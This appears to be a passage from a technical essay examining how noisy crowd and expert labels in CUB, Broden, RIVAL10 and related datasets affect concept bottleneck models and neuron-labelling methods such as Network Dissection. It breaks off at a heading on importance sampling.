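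Most researchers use a processed version of these labels. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, judged the originals too noisy, partly because workers used different words for the same colour. Some marked a species' belly as red, while others marked it as rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues replaced the workers' answers with the majority answer for each species. If more than half of the photographs of crows have the label "black wings", every photograph of a crow gets that label, and otherwise none does. They then dropped the attributes that fewer than 10 of the 200 species still had, which left 112 attributes.

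### A vote across different birds

In ordinary majority voting, several people judge the same image, but here the voters looked at different photographs of different birds, so the vote corrects mistakes only if the birds are alike. Suppose there are 60 photographs of crows, about the average for a species in CUB. If 52 workers mark "black wings" and 8 miss them, the vote corrects all 8 labels.

Now take the northern cardinal, whose males are red and whose females are mostly brown. Suppose 40 of the 60 photographs show males and 20 show females, all with the breast in view, and the workers make a few mistakes:

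| Concept | Males marked (of 40) | Females marked (of 20) | Wrong labels before the vote | Label after the vote | Wrong labels after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 34 | 2 | 8 | Present in all 60 | 20 |
| Brown breast | 1 | 17 | 4 | Absent from all 60 | 20 |

The vote corrects the labels of the 6 males whose red breasts the workers missed, but it also labels every female as having a red breast instead of a brown one. The label "red breast" now means that a bird belongs to a species that usually has a red breast in these photographs.

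This changes which explanation wins. Consider one unit that responds only to red breasts and another that responds to any cardinal. Against the voted labels, the first detects 40 of 60 supposed red breasts and the second detects all 60. With correct labels, the first would be perfect and a third of the second's detections would be false alarms. (A photograph filed under the wrong species receives a wrong list of attributes as well.)

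Majority voting does not always resolve differences in vocabulary either. If 27 of 60 workers call a belly red and 24 call it rufous, both words fall short of 50%, so the species is given neither color label.

Koh and colleagues consider their rule mostly accurate for this dataset, but acknowledge exceptions due to sex, age and hidden parts. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) describe one group of exceptions in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. Most photographs of black terns in CUB show black underparts, but a minority show white ones. A model trained on the voted labels tends to identify the species of the white-bellied birds correctly only when it wrongly predicts black underparts. If a user corrects the underparts to white, the model can then get the species wrong.

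Hidden parts cause a similar problem. Koh and colleagues simulated users correcting a model's concept predictions and set a concept to "absent" if the part was out of view. Shin and colleagues applied the same rule to photographs where all the model's concept predictions already matched the voted labels, so the corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the species error rose to more than seven times its original level. The model had learned from the labels that a black tern has black wings whether or not the wings are in the picture, so it treated hidden wings marked "absent" as evidence for another species.

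### How often the two sets of labels disagree

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the voted, class-level labels with the workers' original, image-level labels for the same 112 attributes. The two sets agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers rated as definite, about 55% of the total, raised agreement only to 84%. The researchers conclude that the mismatch is structural and does not come mainly from hesitant guesses.

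The two sets would often agree by chance, since most attributes are absent from most birds. Koh and colleagues report an average of about one positive label for every nine negative ones. If a tenth of the class-level labels are positive, 82% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.19. If a fifth are positive, kappa is about 0.49. Both values are below the looser standard of 0.67 mentioned earlier.

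In about 64% of the disagreements, the worker marked a concept as present and the class-level label marks it as absent. Hidden parts cannot explain these cases, because a worker who cannot see a part would mark its concepts as absent. Some workers will have seen a real minority plumage, like that of the female cardinal. Others will have made a mistake or used a colour word that most workers did not choose. The certainty ratings do little to separate these explanations, since a worker who does not know the word "rufous" can be quite sure that a belly is red.

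In the remaining disagreements, about 36%, the worker did not mark a concept that the species is supposed to have. Pose, distance or a branch can hide the part. Agreement was lowest for concepts that are hard to see in many photographs, such as details of the tail.

### What 95% concept accuracy means

Concept bottleneck models usually predict the class-level labels of CUB with an accuracy of 95% to 97%. Saralajew and colleagues argue that such scores are a warning sign. A model that predicted exactly what each worker saw would agree with the class-level labels on only 82% of pairs. To score much higher, a model has to predict a red breast for a female cardinal and black wings for a tern whose wings are out of view. It can do this by recognising the species and predicting the concepts that usually go with it.

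A model that only identified the species and listed that species' concepts, without examining the wings or beak for individual attributes, would achieve scores like the published ones. Suppose it identifies the species correctly in 75% of photographs and, in the other 25%, confuses the bird with a species that shares 85% of its labels. Its concept accuracy would be 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.85 ≈ 96%.

The 82% figure is not a strict limit, however, because it measures agreement with fallible workers. If the true state of the photographs matches the class-level labels on a share a of pairs, and workers err with probability e independently of this, then

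0.82 = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If the workers' error rate is 5%, *a* is 86%. If it is 13%, the rate Oikarinen and colleagues measured for Mechanical Turk workers on a different task, *a* is 93%. A faithful model would reach 95% if the error rate were about 14%. That rate is plausible, so high concept accuracy alone does not prove that a model relies on species cues.

In another comparison from the audit, Saralajew and colleagues scored models trained on class-level labels against the workers' image-level labels, and accuracy fell from about 95% to 81%. A fixed table that assigns the same concepts to every bird of a species would score 82% on that test. A model that recognized differences within a species, such as which cardinals were brown, should beat the table, but models trained on the image-level labels reached only 80%. Errors by the workers may therefore prevent any model from doing much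 better.

### Species accuracy that the concepts cannot explain

To measure how well the concepts predict the species, the auditors also trained three kinds of classifier on the workers' image-level labels, without the photographs. The best classifier identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. (Class-level labels would make this test trivial, because each species has its own fixed list of them.) Published bottleneck models commonly exceed 70%, and the best one in Koh and colleagues' paper reached about 80%.

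Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the middle of a plausible range, not a ceiling, because the labels contain errors and a vision model can legitimately use details that a yes-or-no label discards, such as the exact shade of a brown wing. Still, a model that gets twice as many species right as its stated concepts would allow is using other information. The purpose of the audit was to find where that information enters.

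Extra information could bypass the concept scores in a concept embedding model, a variant that passes several numbers per concept to the species classifier but shows the user only one score. To test this, the auditors trained a new, simple classifier on the visible scores alone. For models trained on class-level labels, species accuracy fell from 76.9% to 69.7% for the embedding model and from 72.6% to 69.0% for an ordinary bottleneck model, so most of the extra information was in the concept scores. The embedding model's accuracy fell more when it was trained on image-level labels, from 67.5% to 52.2%.

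To find out how species information got into the scores, the auditors varied how much of the photograph could affect each score. With a standard network, where each score can depend on most or all of the bird, a simple classifier recovered the species from the concept scores 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 43%, close to what is possible from the workers' labels, with a network that computes each score from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of the image. With patches 17 and 9 pixels wide, it fell to 32% and 16%.

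Only part of this loss comes from removing illegitimate clues. Accuracy on the class-level concepts also fell, from 95.8% with the standard network to 90.4%, 84.0% and 76.2% as the patches shrank, and a small patch can cut off the shape or pattern that defines a concept. The auditors also caution that replacing the network may change more than its field of view. When they trained the 33-pixel network to predict species and concepts together, instead of concepts only, the concept scores became better clues to the species, raising species accuracy from 43% to 55%, but described the bird less accurately, with concept accuracy falling from 90.4% to 70.6%.

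### The head in place of the wing

Small patches also make it possible to see exactly where the evidence for a concept came from. Saralajew and colleagues recorded the patch that gave each concept its highest score and checked whether it lay within about 34 pixels of the part the concept names, in images 224 pixels wide. They compared training on class-level labels with training on the workers' image-level labels:

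| Part named by the concept | Near the right part, class-level training | Near the right part, image-level training |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level training, models predicted concepts of the body, wings and tail mostly from the head. Every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so the patch that best identifies the species, often the head, also best predicts all of its concepts. Image-level training makes the head less useful for predicting the other parts, because two birds with similar heads can have different wing labels.

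The comparison covers only concepts that the model correctly predicted as present and whose parts were visible, so it excludes false alarms. Even so, the gap for the body is large. Image-level labels helped much less with tails and legs, which are small and often at the edge of the bird.

In the patch-based model with class-level training, blurring the part of the photograph that a concept names lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.755 for head concepts but only 0.135 for other parts, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the concept embedding model, blurring the named part changed concept scores by just 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user reading the scores would have had little idea why the prediction changed. Edited and synthetic bird images, such as those in synCUB and SUB, allow a more direct test because the researcher knows which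 attribute has changed.

If a model predicts "striped tail" from the head, an accurate heatmap will highlight the head and score badly against an outline of the tail, as in the earlier example of woodpeckers and bark.

### Adding errors on purpose

Two studies from 2025 measured how additional label errors affect concept bottleneck models. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each concept label in the training data independently with a fixed probability. They used CUB and Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which covers 50 kinds of animal.

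| Labels reversed | Concept accuracy, CUB | Species accuracy, CUB | Class accuracy, AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 41.9% |

Reversing only 10% of the labels lowered species accuracy on CUB by 16.6 points. This is partly because the concepts are rare, so false positives soon outnumber true ones. When 40% of labels are reversed, one positive label in seven is correct.

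The average concept accuracy of 85.4% in the last row includes a small group of concepts with much lower accuracy. Park and colleagues found that accuracy fell more than average for about 23% of concepts. With 40% of labels reversed, accuracy was 39.6% on these concepts and 98.6% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most to the species prediction were all among that 23%. Even when every concept prediction was corrected at test time, species accuracy was 53.1% for the model trained with 40% of labels reversed, compared with 99.8% for the model trained without added errors.

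Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, also reversed 10% to 40% of labels at random, but one of their experiments on CUB used a more realistic pattern. They reversed 10% of the labels that workers had rated as definite, 20% of those with the next rating, and so on up to 40% for parts that were not visible. An ordinary bottleneck model's species accuracy fell only two points, from 75.3% to 73.3%. The AUC of its concept predictions fell more, from 0.937 to 0.876. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one.

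That is a much smaller loss of species accuracy than Park and colleagues found, although the overall reversal rate must have been at least 14% if just over half the ratings were "definite". Part of the difference may arise because Penaloza and colleagues trained their models on concepts and species together and left the species names correct. Concept scores can then carry species information even when the concept labels are wrong, an effect seen directly in the audit. Species accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the quality of concept labels in jointly trained models.

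Penaloza and colleagues also propose a training method that is less sensitive to errors. It compares each label with a guess drawn at random from the model's predictions, and adjusts the model only if the two differ. The bottleneck model trained this way reached 79.3% with the certainty-based errors and 80.0% without them. The method should help with scattered errors, but it cannot help with the female cardinal, because every cardinal in the training data has the same label and nothing in the labels shows that hers is wrong.

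Both studies start from Koh and colleagues' class-level labels, which may contain errors even before any are added. The audit offers a rough comparison with real disagreement. Its ordinary bottleneck model identified 72.6% of species when trained on class-level labels and 58.2% when trained on the workers' own answers, which differ from the class-level labels on 18% of pairs. This loss of 14 points compares with 24 when Park and colleagues reversed 20% at random. The models differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a smaller loss makes sense because some of the workers' departures from the class-level labels accurately describe the photograph.

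### The workers' labels as an answer key

New benchmarks still use CUB's attributes as correct answers. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents Bio-VQA, 1.86 million questions for models that answer questions about images. About 600,000 of them come from CUB attributes. If a worker marked "wing colour: brown", the question is what colour the wing is, and the correct answer is "brown". These questions test a model's perception rather than an explanation of it, but their answers also depend on a single worker.

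Bio-VQA has some safeguards. It uses the image-level labels, so female cardinals are not automatically labelled as having red breasts, and it filters attributes by the workers' certainty. It also gives partial credit for similar colours, which should reduce the penalty for answering "red" when the worker chose "rufous". Three people rated 306 answers to check this scoring rule, but not the workers' labels, and they agreed with the rule nearly as often as with one another.

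One of the sample questions in the paper shows why such a check would be worthwhile. The question is about the most prominent visible trait of a California gull, and the answer marked correct is "breast color: red". California gulls have white breasts, and "underparts color: white" is among the options marked wrong. A worker may have made the mistake, or the researchers may have introduced it when they turned labels into questions. On the benchmark's questions about physical attributes, 18 models scored an average of 0.57, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Without an estimate of the answer key's error rate, readers cannot tell how much of the shortfall is due to the models.

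### What ornithologists would fix

Ornithologists would clearly help with vocabulary, because they know what "rufous" means, where the nape ends and the crown begins, and which markings count as stripes. With a shared list of definitions, they would split fewer votes between similar colours. They would probably also mark fewer absent concepts as present, which matters most for rare concepts. Better image-level labels might raise species accuracy from the concepts alone above 37.5%, but none of these studies had ornithologists relabel the photographs, so the size of the gain is unknown. Relabelling a few hundred photographs would be enough for a first estimate, provided the sample included pairs on which the worker and the class-level label already agreed.

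An ornithologist could not see a wing hidden behind a branch any better than a crowd worker could. Like Aroyo and Welty's medical experts, ornithologists might even label what they know instead of what they see. A worker who cannot name the bird knows less about how its hidden parts should look, but may still guess. In one photograph from the audit, only the head is visible, but the worker marked concepts for the body and tail.

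Annotators need a third answer, "not visible", for parts that are hidden in the image. CUB's lowest certainty rating already provides one, but Koh and colleagues' class-level labels do not preserve it. A benchmark could use the rating to exclude those image–concept pairs from the score instead of counting them as present or absent.

Differences between the sexes also require a change in procedure. If ornithologists wrote one list of attributes per species, the female cardinal's breast would still be labelled incorrectly. They could sort each species' photographs into male, female and juvenile plumages and write a separate list for each plumage, which would require one judgement per photograph instead of 312.

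Koh and colleagues' paper also includes a dataset labeled by experts, which has its own false negatives. Radiologists examined knee X-rays for signs of arthritis such as bone spurs. Two graded the overall severity and a third settled certain disagreements, but only one judged most of the individual signs. Radiologists assessed these signs only in patients who had reached a set level of severity in at least one knee at some point in the study. The dataset records the signs as absent in all other patients, although no radiologist had assessed them.

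## Network Dissection: one trained annotator beside crowd labels

CUB's attributes describe a whole photograph, so they can show that a unit responds to photographs of striped wings, but not that it responds to the wing itself. Showing that requires labels for each pixel. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used such labels to name the units of image classifiers automatically. They merged several older datasets into one called Broden ("broadly and densely labelled"). One very practised annotator outlined many of its objects, while crowd workers labelled the materials and textures.

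### From an activation map to a name

A convolutional network computes each unit's value at every point of a coarse grid over the image, producing an activation map. Network Dissection collects a unit's maps for all images in Broden and sets a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of grid points. It then enlarges each map to the size of the image's labels and keeps the region above the threshold.

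Network Dissection then compares this region with the mask of every concept, meaning the pixels labelled with that concept. The score is the intersection over union of region and mask, with the areas summed over the whole collection. Only images with labels of the relevant type count, so a photograph without texture labels can't lower the score of a texture unit. The unit takes the name of the highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

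Suppose the images contain a million points. The unit exceeds its threshold at 5,000 of them, the labels mark lamps at 8,000, and 1,000 points are in both groups. The score is 1,000 / (5,000 + 8,000 − 1,000), or 0.083. The unit is therefore named "lamp", although four fifths of the points above its threshold are on other things.

The cut-off is lenient for small concepts and strict for large ones. If a concept covers the same area as the unit's region, an overlap of about 8% is enough. But if a concept covers more than 12.5% of the images, as walls might in a collection of interiors, a unit that responds only to walls cannot pass unless it exceeds its threshold more often than usual in the images that count. Otherwise its score stays below 0.5 / 12.5, which is 0.04. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of named units but not the order of the networks they compared.

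In one experiment on those networks, which are now outdated, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures of them, which preserved all the information in the layer. The number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Poor labels are unlikely to explain the drop, because the experiment used the same labels for both versions.

Bau and colleagues also asked Mechanical Turk workers whether each name described most of the highlighted regions in 15 images. For the last convolutional layer of one network, workers accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of names written by people. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Both comparisons cover only units that people had found interpretable. The automatic names did poorly in the first layer mainly because Broden has few words for simple patterns. In a later layer, the method named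 a unit "crosswalk" that people had described as "horizontal lines". They acknowledge that the method is limited by its dataset, because a unit that detects something missing from Broden will score badly.

### Who labelled Broden

ADE20K, a collection of about 25,000 photographs of everyday scenes, supplied many of the objects and parts. In *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) state that a single expert annotator labelled the images, outlining and naming the objects and their parts. The scene names probably came with the photographs, which the researchers took from three earlier collections.

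The other main source of objects is Pascal-Context, which Mottaghi, Chen and colleagues describe in *The Role of Context for Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation in the Wild*. Six in-house annotators spent three months labelling 10,103 photographs. They started with 80 category names and added more as needed, and the researchers double-checked the annotations. The researchers accepted the higher cost of in-house annotation because they expected less accurate outlines from Mechanical Turk.

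The material labels come from *OpenSurfaces* (Bell, Upchurch and colleagues, 2013), for which crowd workers outlined surfaces in photographs and labeled what they were made of.

The textures come from the Describable Textures Dataset. In *Describing Textures in the Wild*, Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013) chose 47 words such as "freckled" and "zigzagged". Three Mechanical Turk workers voted on each candidate image for a word. The researchers then checked a shortlist of about 200 images per word by hand and kept 120.

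An image can have several textures, but asking about every texture word for all 5,640 images was too expensive. Cimpoi and colleagues therefore asked only about the words most likely to apply, roughly ten per image, and had five workers answer each question. They estimate that this found all the applicable words for at least 75% of images and missed an average of one in four applicable words for another 20%.

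To combine the five answers, they estimated each worker's bias and error rate, much as Dawid and Skene did, and checked the workers against the word already assigned to each image. Most of the resulting probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, which they took as a sign that little noise remained. This inference is reasonable for careless mistakes, but workers who all make the same mistake can also produce probabilities near 0% or 100%.

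| Type of concept | Number in Broden | Source | Who supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE20K | Probably inherited from earlier collections |
| Object | 584 | ADE20K and Pascal-Context | One practised annotator; six in-house annotators |
| Part | 234 | ADE20K and Pascal-Part | The same practised annotator; a separate project |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | Crowd workers |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | Crowd workers, with a check by researchers |
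| Colour | 11 | Computed | A program that assigns each pixel a colour name |

Expert and crowd labels in Broden cover different types of concept, so they cannot be compared directly. If a network has more texture units than object units, the cause may be the network itself or differences in how the concepts were labeled. For example, texture labels apply to a whole image, while object labels follow an outline.

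### The annotator checked against herself

ADE20K's creators tested their annotator's consistency by asking her to label 61 randomly chosen images again after six months. They also had two outside annotators, both with experience of labelling images, label 20 images that she had labelled. The table shows the share of pixels that differed from her original labels, with a breakdown by cause:

| Cause of difference | Same annotator, six months later | First outside annotator |
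|---|---|---|
| Outline drawn differently | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| Different name | 6.0% | 14.9% |
| Object missing from one version | 5.9% | 35.8% |
| All differences | 17.6% | 58.5% |

The second outside annotator agreed on 25% of pixels. A fixed template that ignores the photograph, with sky at the top and floor at the bottom, gets 20.9% of pixels right on average.

The annotator's own naming differences were concentrated in a few images, so the median was 0.3% of pixels while the mean was 6.0%. In one image she labelled a large area "snow" the first time and "ground" the second. Other changes were between "car" and "truck", or "palm tree" and "tree".

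Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the outside annotators' differences to poor outlines. However, the largest single cause of the better annotator's differences was labelling fewer things. The outside annotators averaged 16 outlined regions per image, and the expert averaged 29. An overlooked chair is fairly clearly a mistake, but differences in naming are harder to judge because the comparison uses the expert's names as the correct answers. The test also doesn't show how well a crowd would do, since it involved only two people working separately. Combining several people's outlines might recover many of the missing objects.

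### Rules made in a clothing shop

The annotator is very probably Adela Barriuso, a co-author of the ADE20K paper. She had previously labelled the SUN database, one of the sources of ADE20K's photographs, and described that work in *Notes on image annotation* (Barriuso and Torralba, 2012). She had no training in computer vision. She owned a clothing shop in Palma de Mallorca and labelled images between customers, and by 2012 she had outlined more than 250,000 objects.

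Her expertise was therefore in labelling rather than in the subjects of the photographs, unlike that of an ornithologist or a radiologist. She wrote that she would have had to study engineering to understand some of the pictures. She generally skipped those that looked too difficult at first sight, including laboratories with equipment she could not name, and admitted that this was "a bad thing to do". If she did the same for ADE20K, a unit that responds to laboratory equipment would have few labelled examples to match.

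She kept notebooks of object names, arranged by topics such as kitchens and boats, so that she would always use the same English word for each object. Because several Spanish words translate as "screen", she separated "folding screen", "shower screen" and "movie screen". Her other naming rules were more personal. She labeled flowers in a pot "plant" and cut flowers in a jar "flowers". When a curtain completely hid a window, she labeled only the curtain.

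She also had rules for boundaries. One object's outline had to end where its neighbour's began, and she traced the bars of handrails so that the gaps stayed open. Where she could not see the line between wall and floor, she worked it out from the perspective. She did not label reflections in mirrors or anything behind glass, so she labelled a cake in a transparent container as "container". She was not sure this was right, but felt she needed some rule.

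The main benefit of a single annotator is that such rules stay the same throughout the collection. Suppose lamps cover 8,000 points, as in the earlier example, and a unit scores 0.05 for "lamp". If several annotators had labelled half of the lamps "light" for no consistent reason, the unit would score about 0.036 for each name, too low for it to receive either.

The drawback is that Barriuso's personal rules don't show up as errors. Asking her to label an image again reveals where she forgot a rule, but not where another careful person would have chosen a different one. For example, she says in her SUN notes that she never labelled anything behind a closed window, whereas Mottaghi and colleagues let the Pascal-Context annotators label the pixels of a tree seen through a window as both "tree" and "window". A unit that responds to trees through windows would gain points for "tree" under the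 Pascal-Context rule and lose them under Barriuso's, although neither set of labels contains a mistake.

### One network, two sets of labels

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much an explanation depends on the labelled dataset. They took one network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice, once with the ADE20K part of Broden and once with the Pascal part.

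Network Dissection gave very different names to 60 of 123 units according to the main text, and to 69 according to the appendix. Neither count includes changes that are only a matter of wording, such as "plant" and "potted plant". Some of the other changes are drastic. For example, unit 239 is a "pool table" detector according to ADE20K and a "horse" detector according to Pascal.

Two other methods were also sensitive to the dataset. One predicts the network's answer from the concepts present in an image. With Pascal's labels, "dog" was among the most important concepts for recognising a cornfield, but not with ADE20K's. The other method, TCAV, finds a direction in the network's internal values that separates images with a concept from images without it. For 32 fairly common concepts, the directions found with the two datasets had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means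 the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Each direction still predicted its concept well in its own dataset.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that simple classifiers learned Broden's concepts less well than the scene classes those concepts were supposed to explain. On a measure of precision adjusted for how common each concept or scene is, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. They argue that "toilet" is a doubtful explanation for "bathroom" if toilets are harder to learn than bathrooms. But inconsistent or missing labels would also make a concept look hard to learn, and the experiment does not separate these labeling problems from real difficulty.

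In another of their experiments, 100 Mechanical Turk workers marked which concepts from a list were present in photographs. When the list had 8 concepts, they recognised 71.7% of those the dataset recorded as present, but only 56.8% when it had 32. This fits the ADE20K check, in which outside annotators mostly differed from the expert by labelling fewer objects. It also suggests asking crowd workers about only a few concepts at a time.

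### Photographs, names and labellers

ADE20K and Pascal differ in their photographs, vocabulary and labellers, and any of these differences could explain the changes in unit names. Most of the evidence suggests that the changes come from the photographs. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room.

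One of Ramaswamy and colleagues' tests isolates this effect because it uses no concept labels. They retrained only the network's last layer to reproduce the network's original predictions on each dataset. The retrained versions matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20K and 63.7% on Pascal. The labellers cannot have caused either shortfall, which Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute to differences between these photographs and the ones the network was trained on.

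Some of the other changes come from differences in vocabulary between the datasets. The supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* lists each renamed unit's scores for both of its names. Unit 341 scores 0.153 for "sea" with ADE20K but zero for "sea" with Pascal, where the unit is named "boat". Pascal's annotators probably called the sea "water", since three other units are named "sea" with one dataset and "water" with the other.

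Differences in wording may also have affected a check on whether the renamed units respond to two things at once. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both names. But all nine renamed units labelled "bus" using Pascal score exactly zero for "bus" using ADE20K. The ADE20K label for buses seems to be "autobus", which was the name given to two other units. We therefore can't tell much from the zeros about whether those nine units respond to buses in ADE20K's photographs, and 7 may be an underestimate.

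Measuring the effect of the labellers alone requires two people to label the same photographs. ADE20K's consistency check did this, and its results allow a rough estimate of how much a unit's score would change. Suppose a unit scores 0.08 for a concept that covers the same area as the unit's region, and that labelling differences are unrelated to where the unit responds. Replacing the annotator's labels with her own from six months later would lower the score to about 0.065. Using the first outside annotator's labels would lower it to between 0.03 and 0.045, depending on whether the areas that lose the concept's name are offset by equal areas that gain it.

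The unit would thus keep its name despite the annotator's own inconsistency, but could lose it with a different annotator. Differences of this size could also change a unit's name when two concepts have similar scores. With Pascal's labels, unit 260 is named "food" because it scores 0.069 for food and 0.064 for flowers. Such differences could hardly explain the gap in unit 239's scores for "horse", which are 0.011 with ADE20K and 0.171 with Pascal. A direct test of the annotator's effect would be to have a crowd relabel several hundred of ADE20K's photographs, using the same list of names, and run Network Dissection with both sets of labels.

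### Broden's labels today

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing labelled photographs similar to those the network was trained on. They concede that this is difficult because so few large datasets have concept labels, which forces researchers to use Broden or CUB. A fixed list of concepts also limits the descriptions, and descriptions based on Broden did poorly in a later comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues.

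Parts of Broden are still used on their own. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) takes the Describable Textures Dataset as its human reference, treating the 47 words as separate classes of 120 images each. This keeps the one word per image that the researchers checked by hand and drops the additional ones. But Cimpoi and colleagues pointed out that marble can be veined, stratified and cracked at the same time. If an image of such marble is labeled only "veined", a network that groups it with cracked surfaces may appear to disagree with human perception when it does not.

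In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues used a model trained on images and text, rather than stored masks, to check whether a concept was present. This method lets researchers test any phrase, including "horizontal lines", without waiting for someone to outline examples. But the model makes its own errors, which are harder to trace to a rule than the decision to call a cake a container.

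## Mechanical Turk workers as judges of attributes and neuron descriptions

Few researchers can rely on an annotator as practised as Barriuso, so most hire Mechanical Turk workers for a few minutes at a time. They can make these workers' labels more reliable by testing applicants and keeping the good ones, or by hiring more freely and correcting the answers statistically. RIVAL10, a collection of photographs with labelled attributes, mainly used testing, while Oikarinen and colleagues' study of neuron (or unit) descriptions mainly used statistical correction. The 13% error rate used earlier comes from the first version of that study, and the final version gives a much higher rate.

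### An exam for annotators

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope et al., 2022) introduced RIVAL10, a dataset of 26,484 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as dog, frog and truck. Each image is labeled for 18 attributes, such as "floppy ears", "wheels" and "wet", and workers also outlined the attributes they found. The classes are so different that a simple classifier can predict the class from the attribute labels alone with 93.3% accuracy. Without the outlines, it would therefore be hard to tell a beak detector from a bird detector.

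Recognising a wheel takes no training, so the main risk is carelessness. The supplement to *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* describes a screening exam for this, which 218 workers took. It consisted of 20 photographs for which the researchers had set the correct answers, and passing required both precision and recall of at least 0.75. Ninety workers passed, and 39 of them went on to label the dataset. The exam cost $327, or $1.50 per worker.

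The researchers did not base the exam's pass mark on accuracy because most attributes are absent from most photographs. The average photograph in the finished dataset has 4.26 of the 18 attributes. If the exam photographs were typical, a worker who ticked nothing would be right 76% of the time, enough to meet a 75% accuracy threshold without looking at the photographs. A worker who only just passed the actual exam would be right 88% of the time.

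During the main phase, 4% to 5% of the photographs were attention checks, for which graduate students in computer science had supplied the answers. The workers averaged 0.81 precision and 0.84 recall on these checks. They therefore missed about 16% of the attributes present and, at RIVAL10's average prevalence, wrongly ticked about 6% of those absent.

Averages like these are a poor guide to label quality for rare attributes. If the same two rates applied to an attribute found in 1% of photographs, most of its ticks would be wrong, and a perfect detector would have a correlation of only 0.31 with the labels. In practice, false alarms are probably less evenly spread, since few workers tick "wheels" for a photograph of a frog.

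RIVAL10 guards against false alarms with a second phase, in which workers had to outline every ticked attribute and could reject a tick if there was nothing to outline. If this removed every false alarm, the ceiling for the rare attribute would rise from 0.31 to 0.92. However, workers did not have to recheck attributes left blank. If they missed a tail in the first phase, the error remained, and a unit that correctly responds to that tail loses points.

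Each worker completed between 20 and 1,000 annotations. If an annotation means one photograph, the 39 workers made at most 39,000 judgements, so at least half of the photographs had only one judge. In that case, RIVAL10's quality depends much more on which workers passed the exam than on voting.

### What the outlines can test

Applicants for the outlining task took a separate test. They drew five outlines, which had to reach an average intersection over union of 0.7 with the reference outlines. The average on later attention checks was 0.745. A heatmap that matched the reference exactly would therefore score only about 0.745 against a typical worker's outline, so the benchmark cannot reliably rank heatmaps that are all close to correct.

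For seven attributes, including "hairy", "metallic" and "patterned", the dataset uses the outline of the whole object. So a heatmap that covers a zebra gets a full score for "patterned" whether the model used the animal's stripes or its shape.

Moayeri and colleagues also used the outlines for a test that does not depend on what a heatmap ought to look like. They added random noise either to the object or to the background and measured how often the model still named the right class. Their score is

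(accuracy with noisy background − accuracy with noisy object) / (2 × the smaller of *m* and 1 − *m*)

where *m* is the average of the two accuracies. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object. The average is 70%, and the largest gap possible with that average is 60 points (100% and 40%), so the score is 20/60, or 0.33. A higher score means that the model depends more on the object.

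Convolutional networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images had the lowest scores of any group on the noise test, so they depended comparatively heavily on the background. Yet their heatmaps lined up well with the objects, so a benchmark that only compared heatmaps with the workers' outlines would have rated these explanations highly despite the models' dependence on the background.

The workers' attributes may also be poor candidates for an explanation. When the researchers greyed out one attribute at a time, accuracy fell by less than one point for most combinations of attribute and model. The largest average loss for any type of model was about 3.5 points. Moayeri and colleagues infer that the attributes people consider informative are not very important to these classifiers. But a dog with its ears greyed out still has fur and a snout, so a model that uses ears could still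 classify it correctly.

The researchers also looked for units whose heatmaps overlapped an attribute in the photographs that activated the unit most strongly, then checked whether the overlap persisted in other photographs of the same class. It did for some pairs of class and attribute, such as dogs and floppy ears. Most crowd studies of unit descriptions leave out this second step.

### From the top images to all images

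Researchers usually show workers the images on which a unit takes its highest values and ask whether a description fits. If a unit responds only to spaniels, all of its top images show dogs, so workers will approve the description "dog" even though the unit ignores most breeds. Oikarinen and colleagues object that such studies also leave out images on which the unit responds weakly.

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the study, scores a description by Pearson's correlation between the unit's values and the presence of the concept in all 50,000 images of a test collection. Workers see a description and 15 images at a time, and select the images that contain the concept. Each answer costs 0.4 cents, so three answers for every image would cost $600 for one description and $600,000 for the 1,000 descriptions the study compares.

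A small random sample of images would cost less to label, but most concepts are too rare to appear in one reliably. ImageNet's test collection has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes. A random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing none from a given class, and such a sample can't show whether the unit detects that class.

### Importance sampling

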